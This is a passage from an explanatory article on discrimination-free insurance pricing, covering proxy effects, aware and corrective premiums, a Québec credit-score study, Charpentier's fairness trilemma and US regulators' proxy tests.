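In Britain, the dispute was over whether insurers used occupation as a proxy for gender. Actuarial Post's *Occupation not a proxy for gender in UK motor insurance* reports that a premium index from the AA, a British motoring organisation, suggested insurers were giving more weight to occupation and other factors after the ban. The credit rating agency Fitch replied that occupation is a valid factor because it indicates people's driving habits and lifestyle. Fitch also cited a 2011 survey by Confused.com as evidence that insurers had not used it as a proxy. But in 2011 British insurers could still price by gender directly, so they had no need for a proxy. A better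 test would compare quotes for otherwise identical drivers in mostly male and mostly female jobs, before and after December 2012.

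## What does Charpentier propose instead, and what are the objections?

Charpentier proposes keeping gender or race in the data and using it to check prices. Some of his proposals also use it to correct them. In a working paper for the Casualty Actuarial Society, Côté and colleagues explain how an insurer that knows its customers' gender could work out how much of a surcharge for large cars comes from the gender of their drivers.

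### The privacy objection

Customers may not want to tell an insurer their race or religion, and an insurer that holds such information could leak or misuse it. Côté and colleagues acknowledge these concerns but assume that the insurer has the data. They write that guessing the attribute from names and census records helps but does not replace having the actual data.

*Discrimination-free Insurance Pricing with Privatized Sensitive Attributes* offers a partial reply. The insurer sends its claims and allowed variables to a trusted third party, which holds a deliberately unreliable record of each customer's protected attribute. For example, each record might have an 80% chance of showing the customer's true gender. Nobody can tell whether a particular entry is right, but the third party can correct for the errors on average.

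In the car example, 12% of men and 8% of women claim. If there are equal numbers of both, 80% of the customers recorded as men are actually men and 20% are women, so 11.2% of this group claim. Among customers recorded as women, 8.8% claim. The random errors have shrunk the gap from 4 percentage points to 2.4. Errors at this rate always shrink the gap to 60% of its true size, so the third party can divide 2.4 by 0.6 to recover the original 4 points. It then calculates prices free of proxy effects and sends them back to the insurer.

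More noise gives more privacy but requires more data, and the records would be useless at an error rate of 50%. If the third party does not know the error rate, it can estimate the rate from customers whose other characteristics reveal their gender with certainty. A portfolio like the French one, whose variables barely predicted gender, might not contain any such customers. Someone also still has to ask customers their gender, although they could add the noise themselves before answering.

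### Four premiums for the same driver

Côté and colleagues compare an insurer's prices with several benchmarks. In the car example, a woman with a large car would pay:

| Premium | How the insurer calculates it | Her price |
|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | Expected loss given the allowed variables and gender | 8% |
| Unaware | Expected loss given the allowed variables only | 11.2% |
| Aware | Best-estimate premiums for men and women with her profile, averaged in the portfolio's overall proportions | 10% |
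| Corrective | Best-estimate premium, adjusted so that men's and women's premiums have the same distribution | 10% |

The aware and corrective premiums agree here only because car size does not affect claims. If large cars caused more accidents, men would pay more on average under the aware premium, since men are more likely to drive them. The corrective premium would remove that difference too. A fifth benchmark, the hyperaware premium, is the closest approximation to the corrective premium that an insurer can charge without using the customer's own gender.

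The aware premium comes from Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich, who call it a discrimination-free price. The insurer needs data on gender to estimate it, but can then quote a price to a new customer knowing only what car she drives.

### How large is the proxy effect?

Côté and colleagues call the difference between the unaware and aware premiums "proxy vulnerability". Both premiums average the expected losses of men and women with profile x, but the unaware premium weights them by the share of men with that profile, and the aware premium by the share of men in the whole portfolio. Subtracting one from the other gives

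unaware − aware = (men's expected loss − women's expected loss, given x) × (P(man | x) − P(man))

For a large car this is 4 × (0.8 − 0.5), or 1.2 points. For a small car it is −1.2.

The formula does not include the customer's own gender, so a man and a woman with large cars both pay the extra 1.2 points. The surcharges and discounts roughly cancel out across the portfolio, so an insurer cannot detect them from its total income.

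### The Québec study

Côté and colleagues applied these benchmarks to about 768,000 vehicles that one insurer covered in Québec in 2016 and 2017. They looked at claims for damage in accidents where the driver was at fault, which cost an average of about $190 per vehicle a year. The sensitive attribute was a low credit score, which they used as a sign of economic hardship. About 40% of the sample had a low score. The models could also use 16 ordinary variables.

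They used the Wasserstein distance to measure how far apart the two credit groups' premiums were. In its simplest form, this means ranking the people in each group by premium and averaging the difference between people of the same rank. They compared loss ratios (claims divided by premiums) in a similar way to see whether each group was paying for its own claims.

| Premium | Distance between the groups' premiums | Distance between the groups' loss ratios |
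|---|---|---|
| Best-estimate | 116.9 | 0.04 |
| Unaware | 62.7 | 0.28 |
| Aware | 49.9 | 0.34 |
| Corrective | 0.9 | 0.60 |

Leaving out the credit score removes nearly half the distance between the groups' premiums. Deletion had much less effect in Charpentier's French experiment, where 15 variables restored the whole gap between men and women. Credit scores apparently contain information about claims that the other 16 variables do not.

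Proxies account for only about a fifth of the remaining distance, since blocking them reduces it from 62.7 to 49.9. The rest exists because drivers with low scores are more likely to have other characteristics that predict claims, such as little driving experience.

The proxy effect is small on average. Leaving out the score costs drivers with low scores about $8 a year and saves the others about $5, but it could overprice a vulnerable minority by 15 to 30%. The worst-affected group that Côté and colleagues identified had less than three years' driving experience and no property insurance. These drivers made up under 2% of the total and were typically overcharged $70 on expected losses of $540. About four fifths of them had low credit scores, but those with good scores were also overcharged, by an average of $63.

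These results concern credit scores and may not carry over to gender or race. The study treats the driver's gender as an ordinary characteristic. Côté and colleagues also altered the insurer's prices to protect confidential information, so they draw no conclusion about whether that insurer priced fairly. The altered prices do not affect the benchmarks in the table, which they estimated from the claims.

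The aware premium depends on a stronger assumption, that nothing important is missing from the data. If inexperienced drivers do more of their driving at night and the insurer does not record this, the aware premium will treat the extra accidents as an effect of inexperience. Côté and colleagues assume there are no such hidden causes and no bias from studying only people who chose this insurer. They also leave out the uncertainty in their estimates, which could be considerable for small groups because about 97% of the observations had no claim.

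### Giving both groups the same premiums

To calculate the corrective premium, Côté and colleagues use optimal transport, a mathematical method for turning one distribution into another with as little movement as possible. It works by rank. In an invented portfolio of five men and five women, each person moves to the average of the man's and woman's premiums at their rank:

| Rank | Man's best-estimate premium | Woman's best-estimate premium | Corrective premium for both |
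|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | €300 | €200 | €250 |
| 2 | €400 | €300 | €350 |
| 3 | €500 | €400 | €450 |
| 4 | €600 | €500 | €550 |
| 5 | €900 | €600 | €750 |

The insurer still collects €4,700 in total, and within each gender riskier people still pay more. But if a man and a woman both have expected losses of €400, he now pays €350 and she pays €450, a difference the European directive appears to forbid.

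In Québec, equalising the premiums would mean modest surcharges for drivers with high credit scores and large discounts for those with low ones. Côté and colleagues suggest a public scheme could pay for the discounts instead, so other drivers would keep their risk-based prices. Taxpayers would presumably pay for the scheme.

Equal prices can also lead to unequal profits. If women cost less to insure than men but pay the same, the insurer earns more from each woman. *Welfare implications of fair and accountable insurance pricing* (2026) examined this with two French motor insurance datasets and found that policies to equalise prices closed the price gap between men and women but widened the gap in markups.

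### Equal premiums can still contain a proxy effect

Lindholm, Richman, Tsanakas and Wüthrich object that demographic parity and the absence of proxy discrimination are different goals. An insurer can achieve either without the other, and pursuing one can move it further from the other.

Suppose large cars add 3 percentage points to claim frequency, and men's claim frequency is 5 points lower than women's in the same type of car. Women then have a claim frequency of 13% in large cars and 10% in small ones, and men 8% and 5%. As before, 80% of men and 20% of women drive large cars. A gender-blind model predicts 9% for both types of car, so everyone pays the same and demographic parity holds.

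Yet the model uses car size as a proxy for gender. Large cars are riskier, but their drivers are more likely to be men, and the two effects happen to cancel out. The aware premium would be 10.5% for a large car and 7.5% for a small one, so drivers of small cars are paying 1.5 points too much. Switching to the aware premium would fix this, but men would pay 1.8 points more than women on average, even though men make fewer claims.

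A regulator that checked only for equal premiums would therefore approve a price that depends on a proxy, while checking only for proxies would lead it to approve the aware premium and the new gap that comes with it.

The other part of the objection is that the corrective premium depends on the protected attribute. Lindholm and co-authors define direct discrimination as a price that explicitly depends on such an attribute, and the corrective premium meets that definition. Côté and colleagues themselves call it "corrective direct discrimination". It is hard to defend if the law aims to treat individuals alike, but easier if the law aims to reduce a disadvantage that a group already has.

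The hyperaware premium avoids direct discrimination, but it deliberately uses proxies to bring the groups' premiums closer together. In Québec, however, it left them about as far apart as the aware premium did.

### Charpentier's trilemma

Côté and colleagues conclude that pricing cannot satisfy three kinds of fairness all at once: actuarial fairness, solidarity (protected groups must have similar premiums), and causality (each variable must affect the price only through its real effect on risk). The Québec results show the conflict between actuarial fairness and solidarity, since the groups' loss ratios moved further apart each time their premiums moved closer together.

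In November 2025, Institut Louis Bachelier's *A three-pillar governance framework for fair insurance pricing* described these principles as "complementary" pillars of Charpentier's framework. By September 2026 he was calling them a trilemma, in the subtitle of a paper that the SCOR Foundation lists as *Governing Fairness in Insurance Pricing*. Only the emphasis had changed, because the working paper on Québec had already described the principles as conflicting.

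Côté and colleagues allow one exception, where the protected attribute is unrelated to everything else in the data, but the exception is slightly wider than that. For example, gender could be strongly related to car colour without causing any conflict, as long as neither affected claims and the real risk factors were unrelated to gender. Few real portfolios are likely to meet even this wider condition.

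An insurer or regulator can balance the conflicting principles rather than pick one and abandon the others. Zhang, Liu and Shi (2026), in *α-Fair Insurance Pricing*, treat actuarial fairness and solidarity as the ends of a scale. Their method limits how much some customers may subsidise others, keeps the insurer solvent, and lets a decision-maker choose a point in between, though it does not determine which point is right.

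Charpentier (2026), in *Qui doit partager le risque avec qui ?* ("Who should share risk with whom?"), worries that the debate about fair prices may hide the more basic question of whom we are still willing to insure together. A pricing rule divides the cost among the people in the pool, but it can also change who is in the pool if some leave or can no longer afford cover. None of the benchmark premiums measures this change, because they all take the insurer's current customers as given.

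### New York's proxy test

Huang and Xin describe how regulators in the United States have begun to make insurers show that their models do not produce unfair results, rather than simply banning inputs.

In January 2024, New York's Department of Financial Services proposed requiring insurers to show that the characteristics they use do not "serve as a proxy for any protected classes" in a way that may lead to unfair or unlawful discrimination. Insurers would also have to identify which variables cause differences in outcomes between groups. Huang and Hooker (2026), in *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing*, suggest doing this with a test from Colorado's 2023 draft rule for life insurance. The insurer fits one regression without the protected attribute and another with it. If another variable's coefficient changes, that variable was probably acting as a proxy for the attribute.

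In the original car example, adding gender to a regression of claims on car size reduces the 2.4-point surcharge for large cars to zero, so the test correctly identifies car size as a proxy.

The result depends on using claims. If the auditor used a gender-blind insurer's prices instead, car size would explain them completely, and adding gender would change nothing. The insurer would pass even though its whole surcharge for large cars is a proxy effect. Huang and Hooker let the auditor use either prices or a measure of expected costs, but they use prices in their own application.

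Huang and Hooker tested 34 Illinois insurers using quotes that ProPublica collected. They ran one regression to estimate how an area's average claims costs affected prices, then checked whether that effect changed in a second regression that included whether most of the area's residents were non-white. The usual formula for statistical significance flagged none of the insurers, but Huang and Hooker point out that it wrongly treats the two regressions as independent, although both use the same prices. With their correction, the change was significant for all 34 insurers, and for 16 it was also larger than 10%, a threshold they chose themselves.

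This is good evidence that the usual formula can miss changes in the coefficients, but weaker evidence of proxy discrimination. Huang and Hooker had quotes for one standard driver and no access to the insurers' rating variables. The changes show that area risk and racial composition overlap in explaining prices, which could happen without any insurer using area risk as a proxy for race.

To meet New York's requirement, insurers that do not know their customers' race would have to estimate it. Colorado's draft recommends doing so from names and addresses, but Huang and Hooker cite separate work they did with Xin, which finds that using estimated race biases the measured disparity.
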